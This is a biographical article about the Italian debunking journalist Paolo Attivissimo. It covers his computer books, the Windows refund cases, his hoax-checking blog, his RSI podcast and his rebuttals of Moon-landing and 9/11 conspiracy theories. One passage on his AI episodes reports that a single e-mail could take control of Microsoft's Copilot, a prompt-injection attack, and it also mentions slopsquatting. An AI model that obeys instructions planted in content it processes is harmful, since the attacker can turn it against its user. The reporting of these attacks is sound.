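# Paolo Attivissimo: from technical translator to debunking journalist

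## From translating patents to writing about computers

Paolo Attivissimo, born in York in 1963, is a journalist and writer on computing whom Italian speakers know mainly for checking hoaxes. The everyday Italian word for a hoax is *bufala*, literally "buffalo cow". It refers to a false story that people pass on as true, such as a chain letter, a fake warning or a doctored photograph. Since 2006 he has also presented a programme for RSI (Radiotelevisione svizzera), Switzerland's Italian-language public broadcaster. Attivissimo started out as a translator, and in the February 2024 version of the CV on his blog he describes himself as an IT journalist and consultant, technical translator, science writer and "hoax buster".

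Attivissimo has lived in Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, since 2004. He has British and Italian nationality, according to Apollo Lunar Surface Journal's *Paolo Attivissimo* (2008), a short profile on the NASA site that annotates the Moonwalks, and his later CV mentions no other.

### A client's suggestion

By his own account, Attivissimo specialised in English-Italian translation of patents and manuals in his first years at work. He calls the job "nicely-paid but atrociously boring" in *English, please!*, a one-page summary of his website for foreign visitors. Both kinds of text need precise wording. The terms of a patent fix what the inventor can claim, so a translator who varies them for elegance may change the claim. A manual's readers have to follow a procedure with nobody to ask if the wording is unclear.

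In 1993 Attivissimo went online, and one of the companies he translated for suggested that he write a computer book instead of translating one. He accepted eagerly, and a long series of books and articles followed. He doesn't name the company or the book. The suggestion makes most sense if the company already dealt in computer books, but that is a guess.

### The computer books

*Internet per tutti* ("Internet for everyone") is a beginner's guide to the internet. Attivissimo wrote *Da Windows a Linux* ("From Windows to Linux") with Roberto Odoardi as a manual for Microsoft Windows users who want to move to Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and modify. Classici Stranieri, a site that reposts free texts, lists the manual's chapters as PDF files dated July 2003, though the printed book may well be older.

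At the end of 2004 he wrote *L'Acchiappavirus* ("The Virus Catcher"), a guide to computer security, for the publisher Apogeo. *Facebook e Twitter: manuale di autodifesa* ("Facebook and Twitter: A Self-Defence Manual") followed in 2013. He left Facebook in June of that year and kept only a placeholder page.

*L'Acchiappavirus* (Attivissimo, 2006) gives the best view of how he worked. He wrote it for the ordinary user of Windows XP, with a modem or an ADSL line and one or two computers at home. He tells Linux and Mac users to go and gloat somewhere else. He tells companies that any organisation relying on an introductory guide alone is stupidly reckless, but adds that it can redeem itself by buying a copy for every employee. He asks security experts only not to hate him, since they will know a thousand ways round every defence he describes. He tells them that stronger measures would be too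 complicated for his readers ever to apply, and that a partial defence people actually use is much better than none. He also promises protection against 99% of the most common attacks, which looks more like a figure of speech than a measurement.

Attivissimo's background as a translator shows in the book, which discusses vocabulary before giving any technical advice. He uses "virus" for worms as well, because ordinary people do, although strictly a virus attaches itself to other programs while a worm spreads through a network on its own. He avoids "hacker" altogether because journalists have turned a term of respect among programmers into a synonym for criminal, and readers can no longer tell which sense a writer means. For the good kind of hacker, he prefers the Italian *smanettone*, roughly a tinkerer. He also specifies the grammatical gender of "e-mail", following the Accademia della Crusca,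 the Italian language academy, in using the masculine for a single message and the feminine for the medium.

The second chapter anticipates Attivissimo's later work as a hoax-checker by listing common beliefs about computer security and rebutting each one. To readers who think that nobody has anything against them, he replies that this is mostly true but irrelevant, because attackers behave like thieves who try every door handle in the neighbourhood. To those who think viruses are an occasional nuisance, he cites the antivirus company Sophos, which added 824 new viruses to its product in March 2004, bringing its total to 89,112. He then makes the total less alarming by explaining that about 90% of those viruses hardly circulate outside specialist circles, which leaves a hard core of around a thousand.

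In the same chapter, Attivissimo explains why nobody should trust the sender's name on an ordinary e-mail. Senders can fake it by entering false details in the settings of the e-mail program they already have. He connects this to messages with a virus attached that seem to come from Microsoft, false bank notices that lead customers to a copy of the bank's site, and orders that seem to come from a boss who never wrote them. He also promises to give readers, where he can, a way to check that each remedy has worked.

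### Why he gave the books away

Attivissimo put the text of many of his books online free of charge. The terms for *L'Acchiappavirus* appeared at the front of the digital edition. Anyone could copy the file, post it on a website or share it on file-sharing networks, as long as they left it intact and charged no more than the cost of the disk. Attivissimo kept the copyright, and only Apogeo could sell or distribute the book on paper, although readers could print a copy for themselves.

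Some of his reasons were practical. Security advice goes out of date quickly, and he could correct a file at any time. The digital edition had reached version 1.22 by November 2006, about two years after he wrote the book. He had also posted the draft while he was still writing so that readers could find misprints, ambiguities and technical errors, and he thanks more than a hundred of them by name or nickname.

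Attivissimo tells readers of the free file that he won't be offended if they buy the paper version, perhaps for the friends who keep pestering them for help. In *English, please!* he writes that he has nothing against making money but prefers to see people earn it through reputation and quality rather than "lobbying and market control". He says this is why he gets paid to publish things that are available for free. It is hard to know from outside whether the free copies helped or hurt sales, but Apogeo evidently accepted the arrangement, since it still held the exclusive paper rights in the 2006 edition.

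Alongside his books, Attivissimo wrote weekly columns for websites and computer magazines, including Apogeonline, *PC Magazine*, *Linux Magazine*, *Zeus News* and *Computer Idea*. For four years he also wrote a weekly article for the Italian sports daily *La Gazzetta dello Sport*, explaining to its readers how the internet works. From 2001 to 2005 he moderated an online forum for RAI, the Italian public broadcaster. Attivissimo himself is the source for all of this, and he doesn't say in which years the *Gazzetta* column ran.

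### The Windows refund

On the same page he names two "main claims to immortal fame". One is the Servizio Antibufala, his hoax-checking service. The other is that in 1999 he became the first Italian to get a refund for Windows.

Most new PCs came with Windows installed, and the price of the machine included the licence. The licence had a clause for buyers who refused it. According to The Register's *Linux user wins refund for unwanted Windows 95* (1999), Geoffrey Bennett, a laptop owner in Australia, found it in the agreement that came with a new Toshiba. Under this clause, if the buyer did not accept the terms, the manufacturer and Microsoft were "unwilling to license the software product". According to Paolo DF's paraphrase in *Italian Judge Tells HP To Refund Pre-Installed XP*, published on the technology site Slashdot some years later, the buyer was then to contact the manufacturer at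 once about returning the product for a refund. Bennett got his refund, and the PC maker, not Microsoft, bore the cost.

Attivissimo made the same kind of request in Italy, asking for his money back for a Windows licence he was not using. He got a discount on his next purchase, according to the wiki of the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a group that campaigns for software that users control. The wiki's editors don't give the amount or name the manufacturer. They call it the first Italian refund, but the evidence they link to is Attivissimo's own account. It is also nearly impossible to prove that he was first, since someone else may have got money back earlier and told no one, but the editors collect Italian refund cases and list none before his.

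His main contribution was probably his published guide to claiming a refund, which other people used. In *Re: Laptop* (2003), an Italian exchange on a mailing list for Debian Linux users, one member mentions that Attivissimo's article reports a refund from Toshiba only days earlier. When asked which article, the member links to a passage labelled "275 euro xp", presumably the sum and the version of Windows. This is limited evidence, but it comes from strangers with no reason to flatter him.

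The courts, not a manufacturer's discount, established a right to a refund for other buyers, in a case supported by ADUC, an Italian consumer organisation. Marco Pieraccioli, an ADUC consultant, had bought a Compaq computer from HP and refused the software on it. In 2007 a justice of the peace in Florence awarded him €90 for Windows XP and €50 for Microsoft Works. HP appealed and lost in 2010, then lost again in 2014 before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. The Register's *Italy's High Court orders HP to refund punter* (2014) quotes that court's judges as calling the bundling "a commercial policy of forced distribution".

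The old clause could be read to mean that "returning the product" required handing back the whole computer. The Court of Cassation rejected that reading. It held that a buyer who rejects the licence may keep the computer, return only the software and recover the part of the price that paid for it, in a passage that the French free-software association April reproduces in *Are the days of forced bundling numbered?*. The court confirmed this position in a 2016 ruling against HP.

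Getting the refund could still be difficult. Zona-M's *Italian judge punishes Lenovo for not reimbursing Windows license* reports that Luca Bonissi, a free-software advocate, asked Lenovo for a refund in March 2018 and was refused. In June 2019 a court awarded him €42 for the licence and €130 in costs. Lenovo appealed with fifteen arguments over nearly sixty pages. In December 2020 the court in Monza rejected the appeal and ordered the company to pay a further €20,000 for abusing its right to appeal, a ruling that FSFE's *Refund of pre-installed Windows* (2021) also reports. FSFE and the Italian Linux Society have since started a joint campaign, *Refund4Freedom*, to help buyers claim the refund offered in the licence.

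In *L'Acchiappavirus*, Attivissimo warns readers who know him from *Da Windows a Linux* that he is not a Linux purist. He owned three Macs, one Windows computer and one Linux computer, and used whichever suited the job.

### Still a translator

Attivissimo never stopped translating. In his 2024 CV, he writes that he has interviewed and interpreted for three men who walked on the Moon, Buzz Aldrin, Ed Mitchell and Charlie Duke, and for two other Apollo astronauts, Al Worden and Walt Cunningham. He calls himself one of the "reference Italian translators" for the astronauts who went to the Moon. He has also translated for actors from *Star Trek*, *Star Wars* and other science-fiction productions, including William Shatner, Kate Mulgrew, Brent Spiner and Peter Mayhew. In 2016 he won the Premio Italia, an Italian science-fiction award, as translator. His work with astronauts was useful preparation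 for his Moon books because it let him meet the witnesses in person and gave him command of their language.

### Twelve books or eighteen?

The Apollo Lunar Surface Journal profile of February 2008 credits Attivissimo with 12 books in Italian on information technology for beginners, and his CV of February 2024 gives the number as 18. The two figures do not count the same thing, so the difference does not show that he wrote six more books in those sixteen years.

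The 2008 profile says he had "written" 12 books and separately mentions "several others", on internet hoaxes and conspiracy theories, that he had coauthored. The 2024 figure of 18 covers Italian-language books on IT subjects of which he is "author or coauthor". If it includes the coauthored hoax books, he wrote fewer than six new ones between 2008 and 2024. The 12 may also include coauthored work, because in *English, please!* he lists *Da Windows a Linux* among "my books" without mentioning Odoardi. The 18 exclude *Moon Hoax: Debunked!* (2013) because it is in English. Whether they include his 2018 Moon book in Italian depends on how broadly "IT subjects" is defined.

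Profiles elsewhere do little to settle it because they seem to draw on his own text. The 2024 CV includes a short version for organisers to reuse, which changes "author or coauthor of 18" to "has written 18 books". BergamoScienza's *Paolo Attivissimo*, a science festival's speaker page, contains that version word for word, including a joke about owning half a cat. The European Science-Media Hub's *Paolo Attivissimo* opens with the same sentence about him. The NASA-hosted profile also looks like his work, since it describes him as living with 2.5 cats.

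## The hoax-checking service, the blog and the Swiss radio programme

In the Servizio Antibufala ("anti-hoax service"), Attivissimo investigates the chain letters and scams that circulate among Italian internet users. Readers send in many of them. He publishes his findings on his website, on his blog and in a newsletter.

The best independent evidence for when the hoax-checking service began is *Bufale formato cyber*, a January 2011 article in the Italian state police magazine Poliziamoderna. It reports that Attivissimo had listed, analysed and exposed more than three hundred hoaxes since 2002. His blog, Il Disinformatico (a pun on "disinformation" and *informatico*, a computer specialist), is harder to date. It existed by May 2007, because the police magazine links to a post from that month. In *Luna, complottismo e informazione* (2019), an interview with Attivissimo for a teaching journal,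 Gabriele Filipelli calls Il Disinformatico a point of reference for almost twenty years. That roughly fits a 2002 start if Filipelli was counting the hoax service and the blog together.

The May 2007 post was about an e-mail from "Prisco Mazzi", supposedly a police captain, who accused recipients of downloading pirated music. Opening the attachment installed a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a harmless file. The e-mail was written in terrible Italian, but it reached millions of addresses and frightened many people into opening the attachment. When the police covered the case in their own magazine, they referred readers to Attivissimo's post for details and wrongly described him as Swiss.

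### An election with 598% turnout

A case from 2016 shows how Attivissimo works. Just after Austria's presidential run-off, the journalist Marcello Foa wrote on his blog at the newspaper *Il Giornale* that some of the figures did not make sense. They showed turnout of 146.9% in the district of Waidhofen an der Ybbs and 598% for one category of votes in Linz, with 21,060 votes counted against 3,580 registered voters. Foa's headline raised the possibility of fraud.

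In *Antibufala: le affluenze impossibili del 150% e 598% alle elezioni austriache*, Attivissimo (2016) started by questioning whether the alleged fraud was plausible. He asked why anyone rigging an election would multiply the votes in one place almost sixfold instead of spreading the false ones around the country. He calls this the "bungling conspirator syndrome", in which plotters supposedly have total secrecy, friends in high places and advanced technology, yet always leave obvious traces. This is a decent reason to doubt such a claim, but it can't settle a case, since real fraudsters are sometimes clumsy.

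He then checked Foa's source, the Austrian outlet Heute.at, which had reported only the Waidhofen figure. Heute.at blamed the figure on a fault on the interior ministry's website and said the correct numbers were on the town's site. The ministry said that someone had entered the data wrongly. Attivissimo also found that the defeated candidate, Norbert Hofer, had said there were no signs of fraud.

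The explanation for Linz was different, and he found it in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* and in the city's notes to its results. The 598% came from a "special district" that existed only for counting, where the city had put postal votes and ballots from hospitals, care homes and Austrians abroad. Most of those voters were registered elsewhere, so dividing all the votes by the few people registered in the special district gave a meaningless percentage.

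Attivissimo's verdict, based on published statements, was a typing error in one town and an accounting category in the other. He mentions no call or message to Foa, the ministry or either town hall. He wrote that his German was too rusty and his knowledge of Austrian electoral law "homeopathic", and he invited German speakers to check his draft and take it further. He also sent readers to a fuller investigation that another Italian hoax-checking site, *Bufale un tanto al chilo*, had published the same day.

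When the Austrian right formally challenged the result, Attivissimo added this to the article, noting that as far as he knew the challenge had nothing to do with the two percentages. On 1 July, news broke that the run-off had been declared void, and some readers took this as proof that he had spread disinformation. By the next day he had added a notice at the top of the article, partly in capitals, to explain that the reason was irregular counting procedures and that he had written only about turnout. He had also reworded the title and text to make his narrow focus clearer. He complained that readers were accusing him of being right-wing, left-wing, in the pay of the powerful and in the pay of their enemies, and joked that he took money only from Peppa Pig.

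The rewording clarified his finding but did not change it. Two errors remained in the article through all the updates. In the passage on Linz's notes, he attributes Waidhofen's 146.9% to Linz. And 21,060 divided by 3,580 is 588%, not 598%, so at least one of the numbers he copied from Foa must be wrong. Neither error affects the verdict, but a second reader checking the figures would have caught both.

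Not every case ends in a clear "false". The service also has labels for stories that are "under investigation" or "probably authentic".

### Smaller cases, and how he picks them

Many checks are much shorter. By May 2016, more than five million people had watched a clip of the 1995 boxing match between Mike Tyson and Peter McNeeley in which a spectator seems to hold up a smartphone. Some concluded that the spectator was a time traveller. Attivissimo credited Gizmodo, Snopes and *Bufale un tanto al chilo* with the explanation that cheap digital cameras already existed and people held them upright. He added that the dark circle in the picture is far too large for a phone's lens but about the right size for an early digital camera's.

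The same month, UFO enthusiasts were excited because General Mark Milley, chief of staff of the US Army, had warned that future soldiers might face "little green men". Attivissimo's background as a translator gave him an advantage here. In English the phrase is a half-joking name for aliens, but in military jargon it means troops in plain green uniforms who fight without declaring which state they belong to. Milley was speaking to a military audience in Vermont, and Attivissimo cited research on the site Metabunk showing that military publications already used the term.

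In the 2019 interview, Attivissimo advises other hoax-checkers to choose which false stories to investigate and to give priority to those about health and climate. The time traveller story was hardly urgent by that standard, but he used it to explain that such stories make money because they take very little work and attract visitors, whom advertisers want to reach.

Attivissimo describes a procedure for checking photographs that he also uses with students and teachers. They first study a news picture using only logic and what they already know, until they work out that it comes from another event. Then they look for the original with basic image-search tools, which takes a few minutes. He says he learns techniques from Bellingcat, an online investigative outlet.

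### Who pays

Many of the blog's posts from May 2016 open with the same notice, which says that the article is free and carries no advertising thanks to readers' donations, and that anyone who likes it can encourage Attivissimo to write more, even with a "micro-subscription".

He argues that advertising pays for clicks whether or not the story is true, which favours invented gossip, which costs nothing to produce, over careful investigation, which takes time and money. In *Luna, complottismo e informazione* he gives the example of ADNKronos, a large Italian news agency, whose story on "breatharians", people who supposedly live on air alone, became the most clicked article of the day. He says YouTube pays for views regardless of what the viewer thinks, so even people who come to protest earn money for the video's maker.

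A site with no advertising has no advertisers to please and no reason to keep a doubtful story going for its traffic. That protection has limits, because donors have opinions too, and a writer who depends on them may find it easier to attack the hoaxes they already dislike. In 2024 Attivissimo said he was also a consultant on computing and media misinformation for RSI and two Italian broadcasters, RAI and Mediaset, although he partly blames their industry for the explosion of false news.

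Donations also don't remove the conflicts of interest that friendships can create. When Attivissimo recommended *The Last Man on the Moon*, a documentary about the astronaut Gene Cernan, he told readers that he knew one of the film's editors, who had helped him obtain restored footage for a documentary of his own. He added that he had paid for his copy and had appeared in a shot that was cut. These disclosures let readers decide how much to discount his praise.

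Attivissimo told Filipelli that few people in Italy can afford to make hoax-checking their main occupation, while French newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Libération* have staff for it. He also thinks that giving the work away leads people to underrate the effort behind it, although he had been giving away his own books and articles for years.

### Who reads it

Most of the audience figures come from Attivissimo. In January 2011, Poliziamoderna credited the Servizio Antibufala with more than eight million "contacts" since it went online. That figure may be an exception, although it could easily have come from his own visit counter. In his CV of February 2024, he claims over 100 million views for the blog and 410,000 followers on Twitter/X. Each page load counts as a view, so a regular reader may account for thousands of them. The 2011 total covers one section of the blog and the 2024 total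 covers all of it, so comparing them can't show how fast the readership grew.

The blog won the Macchianera award, an Italian web prize, in 2008, 2009 and 2013 as the best Italian-language blog for popularising technology. Its readers were due to hold their sixth "Dinner of the Disinformatici" in Milan in June 2016, at 30 euros a head, with an opening talk on the best science-fiction television since 1949.

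Readers also do some of the work, as they did with the drafts of *L'Acchiappavirus*. In May 2016 Attivissimo posted an English transcript of a talk by Mikko Hypponen, a security researcher at the Finnish company F-Secure. Hypponen then allowed an Italian translation, which several commenters helped produce.

### From Friday broadcast to scripted podcast

Attivissimo has presented an RSI programme, also called Il Disinformatico, since 2006. In 2016 it aired on Fridays. The podcast was the same broadcast, and he announced it on the blog a day or a few days later for anyone who had missed the programme.

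The blog gives a fair idea of what was in the programme. He posted five short articles on each of two Fridays that May, the 20th and the 27th, without the usual notice about donations, most likely because they were material for the broadcast, which RSI was already paying for. They cover the time traveller, the little green men, tips on saving a phone's battery and reasons to use aeroplane mode on the ground. One reports that Iraq had been switching off its internet for three hours a day to stop pupils cheating in exams. Another has the headline "Good hackers hack site of bad hackers", so he had evidently stopped avoiding the word "hacker" by then.

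Attivissimo's item on LinkedIn follows his usual pattern. Thieves were selling the e-mail addresses and passwords of 117 million users, stolen four years earlier, and his own address was among them. He explains why a strong password doesn't help when thieves steal it from the company that stores it, and why using one password everywhere lets them into other accounts too. Then he tells readers which settings to change.

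By June 2023 the format had changed. RSI now presented *Il Disinformatico* as a podcast of "news and strange stories" from computing, and Attivissimo built an episode around one theme, with a script that he also published on the blog. Five episodes from April and May 2025 run 11 to 17 minutes, according to the podcast's directory entry.

Publishing the script on the blog provides a long article for the blog and a text of the programme that people can search, quote and argue with. Attivissimo has also used the blog for RSI's television programmes. In May 2016 he appealed there for volunteers for a *Patti chiari* investigation into whether a person can disappear from the internet. He would search for everything about them online and show them the list in private. Then he and other experts would try to delete as much of it as possible, and the volunteers would have to hand over some of their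 passwords for this.

### Artificial intelligence

The episode of 30 June 2023 was called "The announced horrors of AI become reality. How to react?" Alberto Cammozzo (2023) posted its opening the same day to Nexa, a mailing list on internet and society at the Politecnico di Torino. Attivissimo says in it that when programs that generate text and images first appeared, many business owners were thrilled at the thought of replacing paid people with "digital servants", while many other people feared for their jobs and feared abuses that were easy to foresee.

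He argues that this fear had now come true, citing three recent cases. Fraudsters were using synthetic images to impersonate people, disinformation sites were generating floods of false stories and earning millions from them, and software was producing so many images of child abuse that it overwhelmed the people trying to stop them. Politicians were responding at their usual slow pace. The harm was already serious, and in his view it was time to do something more useful than saying "we told you so", however deserved.

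Two members of the list disagreed. Fabio Alemagna replied that there were already millions of cases of identity theft a year and that people had never needed AI to spread disinformation. He had seen no evidence that either problem had become significantly worse, and asked whether anyone else had. He was more worried about governments fabricating evidence against their opponents, and thought the best defence was to let everyone have the technology. Giovanni Biscuolo largely agreed, though he said he had not listened to the podcast and did not intend to. He thought the word "disinformation" was so vague that it suggested censorship.

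Alemagna's request for evidence was fair, because three cases can prove that something has happened but not that it has become much more common. The objection works less well against the third case. Biscuolo said that synthetic abuse images added to the amount of illegal material without changing the nature of the problem. But the amount was Attivissimo's point, since investigators have to look at every image, and each false one takes time from the search for a real child. Much the same goes for junk news, which people could always produce but used to have to write themselves.

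Later episodes turned to AI inside everyday products. One from November 2024, *Podcast RSI – Rubare dati con l'intelligenza artificiale è facile, se si ha fantasia*, describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a single e-mail could take control of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, on a victim's computer. The list member who shared it compared the flaw to the macro viruses of old Word documents. In both cases, the software accepts instructions from the content it is supposed to handle. An episode of 14 April 2025 was about "slopsquatting", in which an attacker publishes harmful code under a name that AI programming tools tend to invent, and waits for a programmer to install it.

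The episode of 28 April 2025 was about AI "imposed by force" in WhatsApp, Word and Google and, according to its title, "how to resist and why". Another RSI programme supported the complaint about WhatsApp, telling its audience in *Intelligenza artificiale su whatsapp* that the new AI symbol could not be removed, though nobody had to use it. According to his 2024 CV, Attivissimo was not on WhatsApp at all because he refused to give his phone contacts to Facebook, whose parent company owns WhatsApp.

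The episode of 20 May 2025 was about people who use chatbots as therapists. It lasted 17 minutes, the longest of the five episodes that spring. Its title calls the practice a "dangerous trend", in quotation marks, and attributes that judgement to experts. In the Austrian case, he also said plainly that the expertise was someone else's.

The presenters of RSI's talk programme *Millevoci* invited Attivissimo to discuss lesser-known facts about AI. RSI's *Quello che non sapevamo sulle AI* introduces him as "our colleague", a journalist, computer specialist and hoax hunter. He also writes for *Le Scienze*, the Italian edition of *Scientific American*, and had written more than a hundred articles for it by 2024.

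The blog had moved to a new address, attivissimo.me, by November 2024, and it was still active at the end of 2025. The Nexa list's archive shows that Cammozzo shared another of its articles on 18 December 2025. According to its headline, Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, was knowingly taking seven billion dollars a year from scam advertisements.

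## Answering Moon-landing and 9/11 conspiracy theories

Twelve American astronauts walked on the Moon in six landings between 1969 and 1972. Moon-hoax claims are assertions that NASA staged some or all of those landings. Bill Kaysing, a former technical writer at the company that built the main engines of the Moon rocket, published the first influential book on the idea himself in 1976. In 2001 the American network Fox broadcast a programme called *Conspiracy Theory: Did We Land on the Moon?*

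Doubts began earlier than that. In *Luna, complottismo e informazione*, Filipelli asks Attivissimo about a poll published in 1970 in which most African Americans doubted the landing. Attivissimo puts this down partly to less schooling and partly to white authorities' long record of deceit and abuse, which made anything they said look false. He also thinks evolution favoured suspicion, since an early human who ran from a rustling bush lost little if it was only the wind. That may well be true, but it would explain belief in any conspiracy theory.

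### The Moon books

Attivissimo was correcting stories about space by 2003, when he posted an article on the "space pen", which writes in weightlessness. Its inventor, Paul Fisher, paid for the development, and American and Russian crews both used pencils as well as pens, contrary to the story that NASA spent millions on the pen while the Russians used pencils. When Attivissimo (2013) republished the article, he thanked a reader for a donation towards a book, *Luna? Sì, ci siamo andati!* ("The Moon? Yes, we went there!").

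His CV dates that book to 2018 and Filipelli dates it to 2017, but the headline of an October 2015 post on Attivissimo's Moon blog, Complotti lunari (2015), already places the book "next to the statue of Neil Armstrong". The later dates probably belong to new editions.

The English book, *Moon Hoax: Debunked!*, adapts the Italian one. Attivissimo set up a website to promote it in May 2010 and published it in 2013 as an e-book and a paperback. By 2018 he no longer had time to maintain several editions, so he put the whole text online that October and stopped updating the others. Under his Creative Commons licence, anyone may copy, print, give away or translate the book, but not sell or change it. Unlike the licence for *L'Acchiappavirus*, this one doesn't allow a charge even for the disk.

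He lists his corrections on the site. For example, he cut the words "in front of a television audience of millions" from his account of an American rocket exploding on the pad, because historians are not sure that the broadcast was live. The *Table of Contents* page shows more than 759,000 total page views, with a peak in July 2019, the fiftieth anniversary of the first landing. By June 2023 Ukraine was the third-largest source of visits, ahead of Italy. Attivissimo supposes that Ukrainians may have first encountered the subject through Soviet censorship. The 2019 interview includes a contrary story about an elderly Ukrainian woman, who recalled that Soviet schools taught that the Americans had landed and that she refused to believe it because the government said so.

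He still gives talks on the subject. VareseNews' *Perché tornare sulla Luna è più difficile di cinquant’anni fa* (2026) announced one for 15 July 2026 on why returning to the Moon is harder than it was fifty years ago.

### Evidence before anomalies

Attivissimo begins the book with the history of the Moon race, then describes the rocket, the spacecraft and a typical flight. The next chapter presents evidence that the landings happened, and the one after it covers the hoax theories and the people who spread them. He then answers more than ninety individual claims in five chapters, on photographs, film and video, technology, physics, and other topics.

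Presenting the evidence for the landings first helps because hoax theories mostly consist of oddities, such as a strange shadow or a flag that seems to wave. Readers who start with the oddities may feel that every unexplained one counts against the landings. If they already know what else a forger would have had to produce, they can treat an unexplained shadow as a minor open question. The early chapters also supply facts that the later answers need, for instance that the Moon's sky is black in full daylight.

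The evidence, which he summarises in *An impossible feat*, varies in strength. Nobody has confessed and no expert in a relevant field has objected, but anyone who believes in a large enough conspiracy can explain that silence. Most of the documents come from NASA, the agency accused of faking the landings. The lack of any Soviet objection is stronger evidence, since the Soviet Union had a strong motive to expose a fraud.

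Filipelli is most impressed by the dust in the Moon footage. When the astronauts kick it up, it follows the arc of a thrown ball and drops, instead of swirling or hanging as it would in air. Attivissimo says people miss the point because schools teach physics without connecting it to ordinary experience, although water from a watering can makes the same curve.

### The radio delay

Radio waves travel at about 299,800 km a second, so a signal takes about 1.28 seconds to cover the average distance of 384,000 km between the Earth and the Moon. If Houston asks a question and an astronaut answers immediately, a tape made in Houston has a gap of about 2.6 seconds before the answer, because the signal has to travel both ways. If the astronaut speaks first and Houston replies at once, the same tape has no gap. On a tape made on the Moon, the gap comes before Houston's replies instead of the astronaut's.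 An analysis of Apollo 12 audio published by NASA uses separate clocks for the two places for this reason.

Some hoax proponents say that the astronauts answer too quickly. Attivissimo replies in *Why is there no delay in the Apollo communications?* that these people are listening to documentaries, whose editors cut pauses and dull technical talk. Many films of the first Moon landing go straight from touchdown to "The Eagle has landed". In the full transcript, 18 seconds of status reports separate the first contact with the ground from those words.

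One passage in the same transcript can mislead people trying to measure the delay. Charlie Duke in Houston says "We copy you down, Eagle", and Armstrong's next line comes one second later, which is too soon for a reply. Armstrong was still going through the landing checklist and spoke before Duke's words could reach the Moon. Measuring the delay requires a real question and answer.

Timing an echo avoids the problem. Houston's voice came out of the astronauts' headsets, their microphones picked it up, and it travelled back to Earth. Girlanda (2009), in *Echoes from the Moon*, describes how Italian high-school students timed that echo with free audio software and calculated the distance to the Moon to three digits. According to Attivissimo's *Cross-checking*, they measured a delay of about 2.6 seconds for Apollo 11. They allowed for the Earth's rotation and for the radios being on the surfaces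 of the two bodies rather than at their centres, which can make a difference of some 8,000 km. They got about 393,000 km, compared with the astronomers' figure of 393,300 km for that day.

Attivissimo concedes that a forger could easily have added a fixed delay. But the Moon's distance varies between about 363,000 and 406,000 km over a month, so the echo's delay should vary between 2.4 and 2.7 seconds. The students also checked Apollo 17, which stayed on the Moon longer, and found that the delay changed with the distance.

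This is strong evidence that the signals traveled the right distance, but it doesn't prove that people were at the far end. Astronomers could predict the Moon's distance in 1969, so a very careful forger could have matched the changes. Or actors in a studio could have heard Houston by cable and sent their voices up to a relay near the Moon. The reply and the echo would still arrive 2.6 seconds after the question.

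In *Did the radio and TV signals come from an orbiting satellite?*, Attivissimo argues that Soviet trackers and radio amateurs would have noticed that the position of a transmitter orbiting the Earth didn't match the Moon's. This argument doesn't rule out a relay at the Moon, but a relay in lunar orbit would keep disappearing behind the Moon, and one on the surface would need a secret landing.

Evidence also comes from outside NASA. According to *Voices from the Moon*, the Swedish space scientist Sven Grahn and his team picked up Apollo 17 in 1972 with a nine-metre dish in Florida. They heard Ron Evans, who was orbiting the Moon while the other two astronauts were on the surface, so the reception is better evidence of the flight than of the landing.

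### Shadows of unequal length

In one frame from Apollo 11's film camera, two astronauts stand near each other and one has a much longer shadow. David Percy, a British cameraman and hoax proponent, says they were standing at different distances from a large studio light.

Attivissimo tests Percy's lamp explanation in *Why do the astronauts cast shadows of different lengths?* by asking which shadow should be longer. If a lamp hangs at height H, a person of height h standing at distance d from the point below it casts a shadow of length h × d ÷ (H − h). The shadow grows with distance, as it does when someone walks away from a streetlight. In the Apollo picture, the astronaut nearer to the supposed lamp has the longer shadow, which is the opposite of what would happen if Percy were right.

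Mary Bennett and Percy have also suggested that each astronaut had a separate light. The *Photo Analysis* page on Clavius, another site that answers hoax claims, points out that the two men are almost in line with the light. A lamp aimed at one would have lit the other too, and each man would have cast two shadows.

Attivissimo himself attributes the mismatched shadows in Moon-landing photographs to uneven ground. He built a model of the lunar surface, lit it with sunlight and found that a figure in a shallow hollow cast a very different shadow from an identical figure on level ground. The arithmetic supports him, because even a small slope greatly changes a shadow's length when the Sun is low. With the Sun 15 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of 6.7 metres on flat ground. The shadow is about 5 metres long if the ground rises by five degrees away from the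 Sun, and about 10 metres if it falls by five degrees. Few people would notice such a slope in a photograph without trees or houses.

As evidence of the hollow at the landing site, Attivissimo cites another Apollo 11 photograph, AS11-37-5473, in which the flagpole's straight shadow bends as it crosses the ground. Someone who thinks the whole archive is false won't accept one NASA picture as support for another. A bumpy film set lit by a single distant lamp would also produce unequal shadows. The example refutes the claim that these shadows require studio lights, but it can't show where the picture was taken.

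He adds that forgers would have to be "incredibly dumb" to miss such a mistake. He made the same "bungling conspirator" argument about the Austrian election, and here it is much weaker than his streetlight argument.

### "Moonscape" and NASA's journal

One way to counter misleading documentaries is to make a better one. In 2009 Attivissimo started work on *Moonscape*, a free film that shows the Apollo 11 landing and moonwalk with restored pictures and sound in their original timing. Readers' donations helped pay for it, and the Italian educational channel RAI Scuola broadcast it.

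Documentaries usually play "One small step" over pictures of Armstrong jumping down the ladder. In the original recording, Armstrong jumps onto the lander's footpad, describes the surroundings, hops back up to make sure that it is possible, and comes down again before stepping onto the ground and saying the line. A viewer who compares the two versions will find that the timing doesn't match, and may blame NASA for an editor's choice.

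Attivissimo is also a contributor to the Apollo Lunar Surface Journal, which in 2008 introduced him as a "full-time space devotee and part-time moon hoax debunker". Neither that profile nor his CV specifies what he contributed. In his book, he thanks the journal's Eric Jones for guiding him through the jargon. He also mentions a trip to NASA to collect a Moon rock for a science tour of Italy and Switzerland.

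### Undicisettembre

Attivissimo started the group blog Undicisettembre ("September 11th") in July 2006 to answer 9/11 conspiracy theories. Its contributors set out to show that the theories relied on errors in physics, and often on the bad faith of authors who sold DVDs and T-shirts. Undicisettembre (2008) describes the group as informal and non-political, made up of journalists, technicians and researchers. Some, such as Leonardo Salvaggio, use their names, and others use pseudonyms such as "Hammer" or "Brain_use". Pseudonyms make it hard for readers to judge the writers' qualifications, so the credibility of those writers' articles depends largely on their sources.

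The contributors therefore went to specialists. Hammer (2014) interviewed Charles Clifton, a civil engineer at the University of Auckland who had published a study of the Twin Towers' collapse. Hammer later questioned the American demolition expert Brent Blanchard. In *Quanti e quali articoli tecnici confermano la “versione ufficiale” dei crolli*, Attivissimo and Salvaggio (2006) list technical papers that support the accepted account. They were still updating the list in 2024 and warn that its posting date is fictitious, chosen to keep the blog in order.

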